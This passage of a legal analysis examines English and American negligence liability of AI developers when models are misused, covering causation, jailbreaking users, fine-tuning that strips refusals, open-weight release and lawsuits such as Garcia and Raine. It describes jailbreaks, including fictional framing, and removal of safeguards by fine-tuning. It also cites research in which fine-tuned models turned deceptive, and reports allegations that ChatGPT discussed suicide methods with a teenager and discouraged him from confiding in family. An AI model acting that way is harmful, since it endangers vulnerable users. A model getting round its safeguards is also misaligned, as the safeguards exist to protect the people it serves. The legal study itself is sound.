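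In the worked example, the Hand formula required the £2m fix that halved the risk. But if the fix would have prevented only half of such harms, the chance that it would have prevented any particular one is 50%, and the claimant needs more than 50%. On those figures alone, she could prove that the developer was careless and still lose.

She would therefore need evidence about this particular criminal. If the logs show that he tried for an hour to write his own jailbreak, failed, and then pasted in the one from the forum, he probably would not have found another, though a skilled attacker who had already broken into three other models probably would have. The developer could also run the same requests against the corrected model, and A&O Shearman reports that the Taskforce expects simulations comparing different safeguards to help with causation. These tests would show whether the fix blocked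 the requests, but not whether the criminal would then have given up.

The claimant must also address other sources of the same information. The UK AI Security Institute compared two groups of people without a scientific background who tried to write laboratory protocols for recovering viruses. One group used leading models, and the other had only the internet. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times higher for the group with models.

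This is useful evidence, but it does not by itself show that a model made the difference in a given case. An odds ratio of 4.7 would imply that nearly four out of five successful model users would have failed without the model if hardly anyone succeeded with the internet alone, but only about two out of five if half did. Someone who has written a feasible protocol also still has much to do before they can hurt anyone.

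The developer might say that the man could have used an open-weight model instead. According to the Institute's report, open models were four to eight months behind the leading closed ones in late 2025. The argument is therefore quite strong for abilities that older models already had, and weak for those that only the newest models have.

English courts can sometimes help a claimant who can't prove what would have happened. In *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002), several employers had carelessly exposed workers to asbestos, and science could not show whose asbestos had caused their cancer. The House of Lords held that it was enough for each employer to have materially increased the risk. A&O Shearman notes that the courts have not applied this rule outside personal injury, though some lawyers think they should. Even a poisoning victim would have difficulty using it, because she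 is uncertain about one man's choices rather than held back by the limits of medical science.

Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) notes that the Taskforce's final statement gives more attention to a related approach, material contribution to damage. This applies where the defendant's carelessness added to the injury, even if other causes did too. It might apply if the man already had a recipe for a weak poison and the model helped him make it stronger, but it would not if the model only repeated what he already knew.

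Missing records can also help the claimant. The Taskforce suggests that if a defendant's failure to keep relevant information has contributed to the uncertainty, a court may draw inferences against the defendant or view the claimant's evidence more favourably. A court should distinguish between a developer that routinely deletes conversations because it promised users privacy and one that deletes them after receiving a serious report.

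### When the jailbreaker is the one who sues

Sometimes the person who jailbreaks a model is the one who gets hurt. For example, a man might jailbreak a model to obtain instructions for a dangerous chemical experiment, follow them at home and burn himself. His claim against the developer would be much weaker than an innocent stranger's, although he may find it easier to show that the developer had him in mind.

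The developer could first dispute what it had undertaken to do for a user who jailbroke its model. In a *Counsel* magazine article on chatbots that give bad advice, Jasper Wong argues that a court would look at the purpose of the provider's statements about its product, and notes that chatbots produce surprising statements when people deliberately manipulate them. A user who tricks a homework assistant into acting as a chemist can't easily claim that the company offered him a chemist's advice.

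The developer could also argue that the user accepted the risk, which would defeat his claim completely if he fully understood the danger. More often, a court would reduce his damages for his own share of the fault, known as contributory negligence. Pinsent Masons quotes the Taskforce's view that contributory negligence can never defeat a claim completely, and that it might apply to a user who ignores an AI system's instructions and warnings. Enyo Law adds that a court is less likely to find a private user at fault than a commercial one. That leniency makes less sense for someone who works hard to defeat a safeguard than for someone who overlooks a warning. OpenAI has already relied on a user's misuse of its product in defending an American lawsuit.

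Illegality is another possible defence. English courts sometimes reject a claim closely connected with the claimant's own crime, after considering the purpose of the law he broke and whether refusing him a remedy would be proportionate. Using a jailbreak is not generally a crime, so the defence would usually depend on what else he was doing. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) proposes an offence of knowingly bypassing an AI's safeguards. If Parliament created one, developers would have a stronger argument, though a court might still hesitate to deny a badly injured teenager any compensation for using a jailbreak.

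These defences are weaker when the safeguard exists to protect the user from himself. In *Reeves v Commissioner of Police of the Metropolis* (1999), a prisoner whom the police knew to be a suicide risk killed himself in his cell. The House of Lords held that his deliberate act did not break the chain of causation, because it was what the police had a duty to guard against, but halved the damages. A developer has far less control over its users than the police had over a prisoner in custody. But if its logs showed that a vulnerable user had repeatedly used a known jailbreak to get round the model's protections against self-harm, his family would cite *Reeves*, and the developer could not safely rely on the jailbreak as a complete defence.

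## How would the test treat a model that a third party has fine-tuned?

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, and the manufacturer's rule in *Donoghue v Stevenson* covers products that reach the consumer as they left the factory. The developer will therefore argue that whoever altered the model should be liable for the harm it causes. Manufacturers of windscreens, chisels and meat grinders have made similar arguments. The outcomes have depended on what happened to the product after it left the factory and whether the manufacturer could expect somebody else to deal with the danger.

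### Is it still the developer's product?

In *Donoghue*, Lord Macmillan described the retailer as "merely the vehicle of transmission" between manufacturer and consumer. The café owner in Paisley passed on exactly what Stevenson had bottled. Somebody who fine-tunes a model changes it, so on a literal reading the rule on manufacturers' liability stops applying as soon as they begin.

Judges soon gave up the literal reading. In *Grant v Australian Knitting Mills* (1935), the shop had opened the packets containing the underwear that gave Dr Grant dermatitis, so someone could have tampered with it. Thomson Reuters' *Product Liability*, an Australian textbook chapter, explains that the Privy Council required only that the product reach the consumer unchanged "in all its material features". The possibility of tampering affected what Grant had to prove but did not remove the manufacturer's duty.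 The chapter adds that a manufacturer may be liable even if it intended people to mix its product with something else.

A court following *Grant* would ask whether the feature that did the damage was already in the model when the developer released it. If fine-tuning removes a model's refusals and the model then gives out a poison recipe it learned in pre-training, the recipe was already there at release. But if somebody trains the model on a company's stolen security manuals and uses it to break into that company, the developer can fairly say that the danger was not in the model it released.

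*Smith v Inglis* (1978), a Canadian case, helps the claimant where the model already contained the harmful information before the third party fine-tuned it. A deliveryman removed the earthing prong from a refrigerator's plug without permission, and faulty wiring then gave a user an electric shock. The manufacturer was still liable. Thomson Reuters compares the deliveryman to a meddler who releases the safety catch on a loaded gun left lying about, because he only released a force that was already there.

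The comparison has a weakness, because wiring the refrigerator badly was careless whether or not anybody touched the plug. A developer would say that a model that can answer chemistry questions is not faulty, since students and pharmacists need those answers. The claimant would have to show that it was careless to release this particular knowledge protected only by refusals that other people could remove.

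The claim may survive even if the manufacturer's rule does not apply, because most victims of misuse have to rely on broader principles anyway, such as liability for creating a source of danger. The fine-tuning then matters mainly to causation and to how much care was reasonable.

### A windscreen, a lift and a chisel

*Evans v Triplex Safety Glass* (1936) shows how hard it can be to prove where a fault came from. The windscreen of a Vauxhall shattered for no obvious reason about a year after Evans bought the car, injuring the people inside. The judge held that the glassmaker was not liable because Vauxhall might have strained the glass when screwing it into its frame, Vauxhall could have examined the glass before fitting it, and something else might have damaged it during the year of use.

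A claimant suing over a model may have better evidence than Evans did. Nobody could retest his shattered windscreen, but an expert can give the original model and the altered copy the same requests and compare the answers. *Evans* would still be an obstacle if the altered copy had disappeared, or if several people had fine-tuned the model in turn and kept no records.

The glassmaker also benefited from Vauxhall's chance to examine the glass. Lord Atkin had suggested in *Donoghue* that a buyer's opportunities to examine goods might prevent a duty from arising, and his rule for manufacturers applied only where there was no "reasonable possibility" of intermediate examination. Later judges made this defence harder to use. *Products Liability* (2023), by the Canadian lawyers David, Borlack and Bawolska, traces the change to *Paine v Colne Valley Electricity Supply Co* (1938), which replaced "possibility"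 with "probability".

In *Haseldine v Daw* (1941), an engineer badly repaired a lift in a block of flats, and it fell and injured a visitor. LawTeacher's *Haseldine v C.A. Daw* (2021) notes that the landlord's insurance company inspected the lift occasionally. The Court of Appeal still held the engineers liable, because they had no reason to expect anyone to check their work before people used the lift. The landlord was not liable because he had hired competent engineers and could rely on them.

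The supplier in *Kubach v Hollands* (1937) had a much better reason to expect a check. It sold a chemical powder and instructed the buyer, on the invoice, to test it before use. The buyer, a retailer, sold the powder to a school without testing it or passing on the instruction. The powder was mislabelled, and it exploded in a chemistry lesson and injured a girl. The retailer was liable to her but could not recover the loss from its supplier.

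In *Taylor v Rover* (1966), a foreman knew that a badly hardened chisel was dangerous because a splinter from it had injured him, but he neither withdrew it nor reported the incident. Another splinter later blinded a worker in one eye. The court held the employer liable, but not the chisel's maker. The Court of Appeal relied on this decision when it rejected the factory owner's claim over the defective safety probe. According to Estates Gazette's *Howmet Ltd v Economy Devices Ltd and others*, the court reasoned that once a product leaves the factory, its manufacturer has no control over who uses it or how, so the law has to limit the manufacturer's liability.

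A developer can therefore rely on someone else's check only if it had good reason to expect the check and to think it would make the model safe. Knowledge like the foreman's can also excuse the developer, but the foreman's job included protecting the people who used the chisel. Someone who fine-tunes a model to remove its refusals may also know the danger, but he doesn't intend to protect anyone from it. The developer can't treat him as an inspector, so it has to argue that his deliberate wrong was an intervening act.

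David and colleagues would abolish the defence of intermediate examination. If there is a 70% chance that someone will inspect a product, three in ten products will reach users without an inspection, and the manufacturer knows this when it sells them. They ask why it should escape liability to the people those three injure. Their argument applies even more strongly to developers, because people can make any number of copies of one unchecked model. But the defence is well established, as they admit, and a developer could reasonably reply that it has no practical way to test every version other businesses make.

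### When somebody removes the safety guard

American courts have dealt more directly with people who remove safety features. In *Robinson v Reed-Prentice* (1980), a factory had cut a hole in the safety gate of a plastic-moulding machine to make strings of beads. A worker put his hand through the hole, and the machine crushed it. New York's highest court rejected his claim against the manufacturer, although there was evidence that the manufacturer knew what its customer was doing. The court held that a manufacturer need not design safety features that nobody can get round, and that it is not responsible when a third party destroys a key safety feature, however foreseeable the change was.

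If English courts adopted this rule, claims over open-weight models stripped of their safeguards would nearly always fail. The courts probably would not adopt it in such absolute terms, because English negligence law treats a foreseeable alteration as one of the facts that determine what care was reasonable. But they would probably agree that safeguards don't have to be impossible to remove. According to Thomson Reuters, Canadian law does not require irremovable machine guards either.

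The same New York court later recognised an exception that could matter for open-weight models. In *Lopez v Precision Papers* (1986), it allowed a claim to proceed over a forklift truck that the manufacturer had deliberately designed to be used with or without its overhead guard. A claimant would argue that a developer publishes weights so that other people can change them. The developer could answer that it wanted people to adapt the model to their work, not to remove its refusals. That answer is fairly good, although the same files and the same freedom to retrain allow people to do either.

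In *Liriano v Hobart*, 17-year-old Luis Liriano caught his hand in a meat grinder that Hobart had made in 1961 and sold with a guard. The grocery shop that employed him used it without the guard. Under *Robinson*, he could not sue over the design. But New York's highest court held in 1998 that a manufacturer might still have to warn people about the danger of using a product with its guard removed, because a warning costs little compared with a new design. Hobart had known that customers removed the guards, and it began putting warnings on its grinders in 1962. The jury put 5% of the blame on Hobart and 95% on the shop, and a second jury then held Liriano responsible for a third of his injury.

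A warning is useful only to someone who wants to avoid the accident. Liriano could have learned from one that the grinder should have had a guard. A criminal who learns from a warning that fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals has found a way to get what he wants. *Liriano* therefore helps people hurt after an honest business accidentally weakens a model's refusals, but it does little for the victims of someone who weakens them on purpose.

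### How easily does fine-tuning weaken safeguards?

When fine-tuning accidentally damages a model's safeguards, the effects can spread well beyond the task being trained. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write code with security flaws, and some of the models then gave harmful or deceptive answers to questions unrelated to code. Few businesses would choose such training data, and the models are now old, so the experiment doesn't show how often this happens in practice. It does show that a business can't assume that fine-tuning a model for one task will affect only that task, and that it might miss the problem if it tests only the task it cares about.

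Removing safeguards on purpose is easier still. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, an article on American law, concludes that anyone who has a model's weights can do it with modest technical skill. The largest models still need a lot of computing power, as Tse and colleagues pointed out, so this applies most to smaller ones. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), which Ramakrishnan cites, compared models of different sizes with and without their safeguards and found that removing them increased dangerous abilities more in larger models.

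Some researchers are trying to train refusals that survive hostile fine-tuning. Ramakrishnan reports that they have not yet succeeded and that it is unclear whether they ever will. A claimant would therefore struggle to argue that a reasonable developer would have made its refusals permanent.

Filtering dangerous material out of the training data has worked better. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed texts related to biological weapons before training models of about 7 billion parameters. The models resisted prolonged attempts to teach them the missing material, and the filtering did not harm their unrelated abilities. But they could still use dangerous information if a user included it in a request. Filtering is also harder for malware and fraud than for biological weapons, because they draw on much the same knowledge as ordinary programming and persuasive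 writing.

This research matters most when a court decides what the developer should have done. For biological weapons, a claimant can point to a precaution that researchers have shown to work, much as the people suing the tugs' owner in *The T.J. Hooper* could point to a radio. The developer might reply that nobody has shown the precaution works as well on much larger models. For fraud, the claimant may have no comparable precaution to cite, apart from keeping the weights private.

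### Four people who fine-tune or use an altered model

The strength of a developer's position depends on who altered its model, where, and why. The table below gives the likely result in four situations, assuming the model helped to cause physical injury. No English court has decided a case on any of them.

| What happened? | Who could have checked? | Who had control at the time of the harm? | Who is likely to be liable? |
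|---|---|---|---|
| A customer altered the model through the developer's fine-tuning service | The developer and the customer | The developer, and to some extent the customer | The customer if it was at fault, and the developer if it skipped reasonable checks |
| An honest business weakened an open-weight model by accident | The business, if it knew what to test | The business | The business, and perhaps the developer if its warnings were poor |
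| A stranger stripped an open-weight model and used it to hurt someone | Only the developer, before release | The stranger | The stranger, and the developer only if the release was careless |
| Someone else used the stripped copy | The developer before release, and any website that hosted the copy | The later user | The later user, possibly the person who stripped it, and least probably the developer |

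A developer that offers fine-tuning as a service gains little from the argument about alteration, because it alters the model itself, on the customer's instructions, and then runs the altered version. Ramakrishnan observes that not every organisation has the capacity to monitor customers' attempts to train away the safeguards, but a court is unlikely to accept that excuse from a company that chose to sell the service.

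If the developer deployed the altered model without testing its refusals, a claimant would have a good case that the developer was careless. The case would be much weaker if the customer had disguised what it was doing and the model had passed sensible tests. A customer who trained away the refusals in order to hurt people would also be liable, and would probably be easier to trace than most criminals, since the developer has its account details and perhaps its payment records.

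Suppose a farm-supplies company downloads an open-weight model and fine-tunes it to answer questions about pesticides. The training weakens the model's refusals of harmful requests, but nobody at the company notices. A man asks the company's chatbot how to poison his neighbour without being caught, and it tells him.

The pesticide company is in a worse position than a shop that sells a sealed product. In *Watson v Buckley* (1940), a distributor bottled hair lotion that it had received in large containers. According to the law report on uniset.ca, it admitted that it had not tested how much acid the lotion contained. The court held it liable to a person whose skin the lotion injured. The pesticide company went further than the distributor by changing the product. The European Union's product liability law has a separate rule for businesses that substantially modify a product.

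The company might rely on *Davie v New Merton Board Mills Ltd* (1959). An employer had bought a dangerously hard metal tool from a reputable manufacturer. The employer was not liable for the resulting injury, because it could not reasonably have been expected to run the test that would have revealed the fault. Parliament later changed the law for employers, but the reasoning still makes sense elsewhere, and it would help a company that used a respected developer's model unchanged. Once the company has fine-tuned the model, it can't rely on the developer's tests in the same way, because the developer tested the model before it was changed.

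It is less clear what the company should have tested. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) points out that businesses which modify a model may know too little about it to find and reduce the risks they create. The original developer can't predict every modification. It would be sensible for the developer to explain that ordinary fine-tuning can weaken refusals and supply a way to test them, and for the business to run the tests.

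If the developer gave a clear warning and the company ignored it, *Kubach* suggests that the developer would escape liability. But a vague warning might not be enough. Thomson Reuters gives the example of a garage that described a car repair only as "temporary", which might not alert an ordinary customer to danger. A line in the documentation advising users to "evaluate the model for their use case" is vague in much the same way.

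The poisoner's deliberate act would protect both the company and the developer from liability, since neither wanted him to hurt anyone. A claimant would have a stronger case if the chatbot had given dangerous advice to an innocent customer who followed it, because then there would be no criminal to blame.

A stranger who deliberately strips the safeguards from an open-weight model and uses it to hurt someone is plainly liable to the victim, though she can recover damages only if she can find him and he has money. Nobody between him and the developer could have been expected to intervene. Her claim against the developer therefore depends almost entirely on whether it should have released the weights at all, or at least in that form.

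If he publishes the stripped copy, anyone who finds it can use it without his skill. Publishing it is a separate act, for which he may be liable even if he never hurts anyone himself. Thomson Reuters notes that the duty to take precautions with highly dangerous goods falls on everyone who manufactures, passes on or controls them. Some people remove refusals for research or because refusals annoy them, and a court might treat them more leniently than someone who advertised the copy to criminals. A website that learned what the copy was for and kept offering it would also face some risk of liability. Parliament can criminalise the worst cases, and Williams and colleagues mention a 2025 British proposal to outlaw AI models optimised to create child sexual abuse material.

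The original developer is further from this harm, because the deliberate choices of both the fine-tuner and the user separate it from the victim, but it could still be liable. In one case that Thomson Reuters describes, teenagers broke into a poorly secured safe at a quarry, took detonators and gave them to another child, who accidentally set one off at home. The court held that this was foreseeable, although the explosives had passed through several hands. But those children did not understand the danger, whereas someone who looks for a model without refusals usually knows what he intends to do with it.

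### Was it careless to release the weights?

A claimant will argue that the developer of an open-weight model should have taken more care before release because it can't correct mistakes in copies people already have. She can also argue that the misuse was easy to foresee, since at least one of the people who download a capable model will almost certainly remove its safeguards.

A simple calculation shows how much permanence can matter. Suppose a weakness creates a 0.1% chance each month of misuse causing £1bn of harm. If the developer of a hosted model fixes the weakness after a month, the expected loss is £1m. If copies of an open-weight model remain in use for five years, the chance of at least one such misuse is 1 − 0.999⁶⁰, or about 5.8%, and the expected loss is about £58m. A £10m precaution before release would be far too expensive for the hosted model but could be well worth it for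 the open-weight one.

The calculation assumes that the monthly risk stays the same, and it probably won't. Once somebody else has released an equally capable model, a criminal can use that instead, and the old copies add little danger. This would also weaken the victim's case on causation, but a developer that releases a dangerous ability before anyone else can't make that argument.

Releasing the weights is an act, so the developer can't easily rely on the rule that people need not rescue strangers. The claimant can argue, in the language of *Tindall*, that the release made matters worse than if the developer had done nothing. She would still need to identify a reasonable alternative, such as filtering the training data, releasing the weights to fewer people, or offering the model only as a hosted service.

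The developer can reply that the person who did the harm had to obtain the model, remove its safeguards and then decide to commit a crime. English courts seldom hold one person liable for another's free choice. *Smith v Littlewoods* would support this defence even if the developer could have foreseen all three steps, unless the model was unusually dangerous.

It would also point to the benefits of openness. Ramakrishnan explains that outside researchers often need the weights to study how a model works, and that open release may reduce the power of a few large companies. A judge who called a release careless would condemn it for every user, honest or not. Thomson Reuters similarly notes that an adverse decision about a product's design condemns a whole production line, and it recommends some caution because courts are poorly equipped to weigh so many competing interests.

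It is hard to determine what the developer could have known. Ramakrishnan notes that people may discover the best ways to bring out a model's abilities only after its release. Because nobody can undo a release, this is a reason for developers to be careful. But *Roe* would protect a developer that missed something nobody could reasonably have discovered before the release.

Most claims that a release was careless would probably fail. The claimant's case would be strongest if the developer's own tests had shown that its model, with its safeguards removed, gave substantial help with a weapon capable of killing many people, and the developer published the weights anyway. That resembles Lord Goff's example of fireworks stored in an unlocked shed, except that the developer gave the weights away. If the developer was also the first to release a model with that ability, it would lose its best argument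 on causation.

Later discoveries could still matter while the developer keeps distributing the weights. If it learned in June that copies stripped of their safeguards were helping people to make poison, it could at least stop offering the files on its own page. Each further download is a fresh supply, rather like ICI's continued sale of its chemical in *Wright v Dunlop*. Stopping might achieve little if copies were available elsewhere, so a victim would want evidence that the criminal got his copy from the developer after June.

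A developer can also lose control of its weights through theft, and Ramakrishnan points out that poor protection against theft creates a risk of misuse. The developer of a stolen model could not cite the benefits of openness in its defence, because it never chose to release the weights. The claimant would still have to show that physical injury was a foreseeable result of the theft, which the injured boy in *Rankin's Garage* failed to do.

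### Should open-source developers be exempt?

*Open Source AI, Open Liability AI* (Choi, 2026) argues that developers who give their models away, as many open-weight developers do, should not be excused from the usual reasons for requiring care. Choi accepts that giving code or models to the public can be generous and do a great deal of good, but compares the sense that liability would be unfair to the immunity from negligence claims that American charities once had. Courts came to reject the view behind that immunity, that good works entitle anyone to hurt people carelessly.

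*Tainted Source Code* (Choi, 2025) compares donated software with donated food and blood. At common law, giving food away rather than selling it made no difference to liability. Legislatures later gave donors limited protection. For example, a 1996 American statute shields people who donate food in good faith unless they are grossly negligent or intend harm. The comparison is useful because it separates the role of courts, which apply the ordinary duty to everyone, from that of legislatures, which can decide how much carelessness to forgive if the public wants more donations.

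Food is an imperfect comparison, though, because a donor who gives away bad soup either made it bad or failed to notice, whereas the harm from an open-weight model often depends on what a stranger did to it afterwards. Choi's argument shows that a developer should not escape a duty merely because it gave the model away, but it leaves open whether the developer breached that duty or caused the harm. The modifier's responsibility is relevant to both questions.

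AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* argues from public benefit that reforms based on too much faith in safeguards would discourage the development of advanced open models. It includes among these reforms attempts in California, New York and three other states to codify or extend developers' liability for misuse or modification. There is also an economic argument against such liability. A company that sells access to a model can raise its price to cover claims, but one that gives the model away can't, even though other people enjoy most of the benefit.

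Courts have good reason to consider the benefits of openness when they decide how much care is reasonable, as English law already allows. But those benefits don't justify a complete exemption, which would protect even a developer that had done no testing. Testing a model before release does not reduce its benefits to the researchers and small businesses that will use it. The benefits of openness are relevant only when a precaution would reduce them, for example by delaying the release or keeping the weights private.

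Atkinson's *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt* (2025) would hold open and proprietary systems to the same standards, with a narrow exception for genuine non-commercial research that meets strict conditions. The exception would help academics who release a small model to study how it learns. It would need to limit which models they could release, as well as for what purpose, because a model stripped of its safeguards is equally dangerous whether a university or a company developed it.

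### Licence terms and warnings

Most developers publish open weights under a licence, and many licences forbid harmful uses. The developer may be able to take action against someone who breaks that ban. But a clause excluding the developer's liability does not bind a victim who never agreed to it. Even against a user who did agree, English law does not let a business exclude liability for death or personal injury caused by its negligence. The business can exclude liability for other losses only if the term is reasonable or, in a consumer's case, fair.

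A licence can also require a business that fine-tunes the model to reimburse the developer for any claims. This gives the developer some protection when the licensee is a hospital group or a pesticide company, but none when it is a criminal using a false name.

Like trained refusals, a licence's ban on harmful uses could become evidence of which harms the developer had in mind. The developer would argue that the ban also shows care, but a ban that nobody can enforce protects very few people. The supplier in *Kubach* had some reason to think that a retailer would follow its instruction to test the powder, whereas no developer expects a poisoner to obey a licence.

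In *Hodge v Anglo-American Oil* (1922), a case about a dangerous barge quoted on legalguide.ie, Lord Justice Scrutton said that the barge's owners might satisfy their duty by entrusting it to "a competent person with reasonable warning" of a danger that was not obvious. Similarly, the developer of a powerful model could give the weights only to laboratories whose identity and competence it had checked, and explain clearly how fine-tuning affects the model's refusals. If it posts the weights for anyone to download, it doesn't know whether the people who receive them are competent or honest.

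## What have courts done with misuse claims against AI developers?

The main lawsuits over the misuse of AI models are American and involve deaths and injuries. English lawyers can only predict how their own courts would respond. In the best-known American suits, judges have so far ruled on whether a claim can go ahead and which documents the public can see, but apparently not on whether a developer must pay for what a user did.

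Many claims are still pending. By September 2026 OpenAI faced more than 50 suits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to psychological harm, injury or death (Harrison Dupré, *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits*, 2026). Eight state attorneys general sued the company separately in October (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026).

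### How American law differs

In an American negligence case, the judge decides whether a duty exists, and a jury usually decides whether the defendant was careless and caused the harm. A developer will therefore try to end the case early with a motion to dismiss. In ruling on the motion, the judge assumes that the allegations are true, much as the House of Lords did with the snail in *Donoghue*. If the motion fails, the developer must hand over internal documents and may face a jury that sympathises with a bereaved family, so many defendants settle at that point.

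American courts are also more willing than English courts to hold a defendant liable for someone else's foreseeable crime. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, a crime does not excuse a careless defendant if the risk of that crime was part of what made its conduct careless. English judges reached a similar result in *Haynes v Harwood*, the case of the bolting horses, but they treat such cases as exceptions.

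American states differ on how much foreseeability matters. In Florida, a defendant generally owes a duty if its conduct creates a "foreseeable zone of risk", so foreseeability counts for more there than in England. California is closer to the English approach. Its Supreme Court held in *Brown v USA Taekwondo* (2021) that someone who did not create a danger usually has no duty to protect others from it, unless they have a special relationship with the victim or the wrongdoer.

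A manufacturer can also argue that somebody misused its product. In California, misuse is a complete defense to a product liability claim only if it was so extraordinary that the manufacturer could not reasonably have foreseen it, although a user's own fault can reduce the damages. A developer that pays people to jailbreak its models before release may struggle to argue that jailbreaks were unforeseeable. New York's rule in *Robinson v Reed-Prentice*, which involved an altered safety gate, is more favorable to manufacturers.

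English law has no close equivalent of the US First Amendment, which protects free speech and can block claims for damages as well as criminal charges. In *Winter v G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became seriously ill after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms to decide which ones to eat. A US federal appeal court rejected their claim against the publisher, partly because product liability law covers physical objects and not the ideas in a book.

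The protection has limits. In *Rice v Paladin Enterprises* (1997), another federal appeal court allowed murder victims' families to sue the publisher of a contract-killing manual that the murderer had followed. But the publisher had conceded, for the purposes of that ruling, that it intended to help criminals, and an AI developer is unlikely to concede that.

A separate defence, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act 1996, prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that somebody else provided, so people can rarely sue a social network over another user's post. The defence fits a chatbot poorly because a chatbot writes its own answers. A developer can argue that those answers depend on what the user typed and on other people's writing in the training data, but this argument seems weak when the model has composed a new plan for a particular user.

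### What happened when victims sued gun makers?

Crime victims in the United States have sued gun manufacturers for decades, and those cases are the closest older parallel to claims over AI misuse. Courts decided some of them under ordinary negligence law and others under a statute that protects only the gun industry.

*Hamilton v Beretta* (2001) was decided under ordinary negligence law. Relatives of people killed with handguns, and one survivor, sued manufacturers for distributing their guns so carelessly that criminals could easily get them. A federal jury found several manufacturers liable to the survivor, Stephen Fox. The appeal court then asked New York's highest court whether the manufacturers had owed him a duty, and it answered that they had not.

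The New York judges said that foreseeability does not by itself create a duty. A gun typically passed through a distributor, a shop and a lawful buyer before a criminal obtained it, and there were a great many possible victims. Nobody had found the gun used to shoot Fox, so he could not show that better marketing practices would have kept it from the shooter. The judges left room for a different result where a supplier knows, or has reason to know, that a particular recipient is dangerous.

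A supplier's knowledge about a particular buyer can matter a great deal, as it did in *Delana v CED Sales* (2016). Janet Delana telephoned a Missouri gun shop and begged the staff not to sell a gun to her daughter, who had a severe mental illness. Two days later the shop sold her daughter a gun, and within hours the daughter killed her father. Missouri's Supreme Court allowed Delana to sue for negligent entrustment, which means carelessly supplying something dangerous to a person likely to misuse it.

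By then Congress had passed the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act 2005, which blocks most claims against gun manufacturers and sellers over criminal misuse. The Act has exceptions for negligent entrustment and for knowing breaches of the laws on selling guns. In *Smith & Wesson v Mexico* (2025), the Mexican government relied on the second exception, alleging that manufacturers had aided and abetted American dealers who illegally supplied guns to traffickers for Mexican cartels.

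The US Supreme Court unanimously rejected Mexico's claim against the manufacturers. Aiding a crime requires some intention to help it succeed, and Mexico had not identified particular illegal sales that the manufacturers had assisted. Knowing that some unidentified dealers broke the law and doing too little to stop them was not enough.

AI developers have no immunity like the gun industry's, so the result in *Smith & Wesson* does not protect them. The Court's reasoning about aiding and abetting could still help them, because some claimants accuse OpenAI of giving a school shooter "substantial assistance and encouragement". Ordinary negligence requires no intention to help, so *Hamilton* would be more useful to a developer against that claim. The comparison suits open-weight models better than hosted ones, because Beretta never dealt with the man who shot Fox, whereas the developer of a hosted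 model deals with every user directly.

### Garcia: is a chatbot a product?

The lawsuits against AI developers involve three situations that people often confuse:

- a user harms himself,
- a user harms somebody else with help that the model gave without any trick, or
- a user gets round a safeguard and then causes harm.

The leading ruling concerns self-harm. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of intense conversations with fictional characters on the chatbot app Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's developer, Character Technologies, its founders and Google. She alleged that they had designed the app to make children emotionally dependent on it and released it without adequate protection. Character Technologies argued that the First Amendment protected its chatbot's words.

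In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, of the federal court in Orlando, allowed most of the claims in *Garcia v Character Technologies* to proceed. She declined to hold, at that stage, that the chatbot's output was speech. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as its lack of age checks, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. She also held that Garcia had sufficiently alleged a duty, because releasing the app had created a foreseeable risk.

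The court also let Garcia proceed against Google, which she accused of helping to build the underlying model into the app. Under American law, a component supplier can be liable if it plays a substantial part in building the component into a defective product. Of the claims in *Garcia*, this one is closest to a claim against a developer whose model another business adapts. But Garcia alleged unusually close ties between the companies, since Character's founders had worked on the technology at Google. A developer that only published weights for strangers to download would participate much less.

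Character Technologies and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and several other families, so no jury decided whether her allegations were true, and no appeal court reviewed the ruling, which other judges do not have to follow. The ruling is also weak authority on misuse, because no criminal's decision came between the app and the death, and the claim did not depend on anyone bypassing a safeguard.

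### Raine: the user who got round the safeguards

*Raine v OpenAI* raises misuse more directly. Adam Raine, aged 16, killed himself in California in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a San Francisco court that August. They allege that ChatGPT discussed suicide methods with him, discouraged him from confiding in his family and offered to draft a note. They also allege that OpenAI's monitoring flagged 377 messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, but never ended a conversation.

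In its formal answer in November 2025, OpenAI denied causing Adam's death and blamed it at least partly on his misuse of ChatGPT. Its terms banned people under 18 from using the service without a parent's consent, and anyone from using it for self-harm or bypassing its protections. OpenAI said that ChatGPT had urged him more than 100 times to seek help, and that he had thought about suicide long before he used ChatGPT. OpenAI also relied on Section 230.

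The misuse defence has some force if Adam repeatedly ignored good advice and worked hard to get different answers. But his parents allege that ChatGPT told him it could discuss the subject if he wanted the information for a story. If that is true, OpenAI can hardly call the trick unforeseeable. Pretending a request is fictional is also one of the oldest and best-known jailbreaks. The ban in the terms of use may count against OpenAI too, as a licence's ban on harmful uses could.

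An English court would probably treat the defence as a question of causation and contributory negligence, and the Raines would cite *Reeves*, in which a prisoner killed himself in custody. Adam's age would also make a court reluctant to reduce the damages much.

No court appears to have ruled on the misuse defence in *Raine*. Many similar claims have followed, and 33 suits are now before Judge Ethan Schulman in San Francisco, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). OpenAI argues in those cases that ChatGPT is a service and not a product, which, if accepted, would defeat the strict liability claims but not the negligence claims. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco* (2026) reported on 1 December that it was still an open question whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible.

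### Florida State: what could OpenAI have known?

In April 2025 a gunman killed two people and wounded several others at Florida State University. The widow of one of the dead alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack. A survivor filed a separate federal suit in August 2026 against OpenAI and more than a dozen affiliated companies, as Sutton (2026) reported in *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*.

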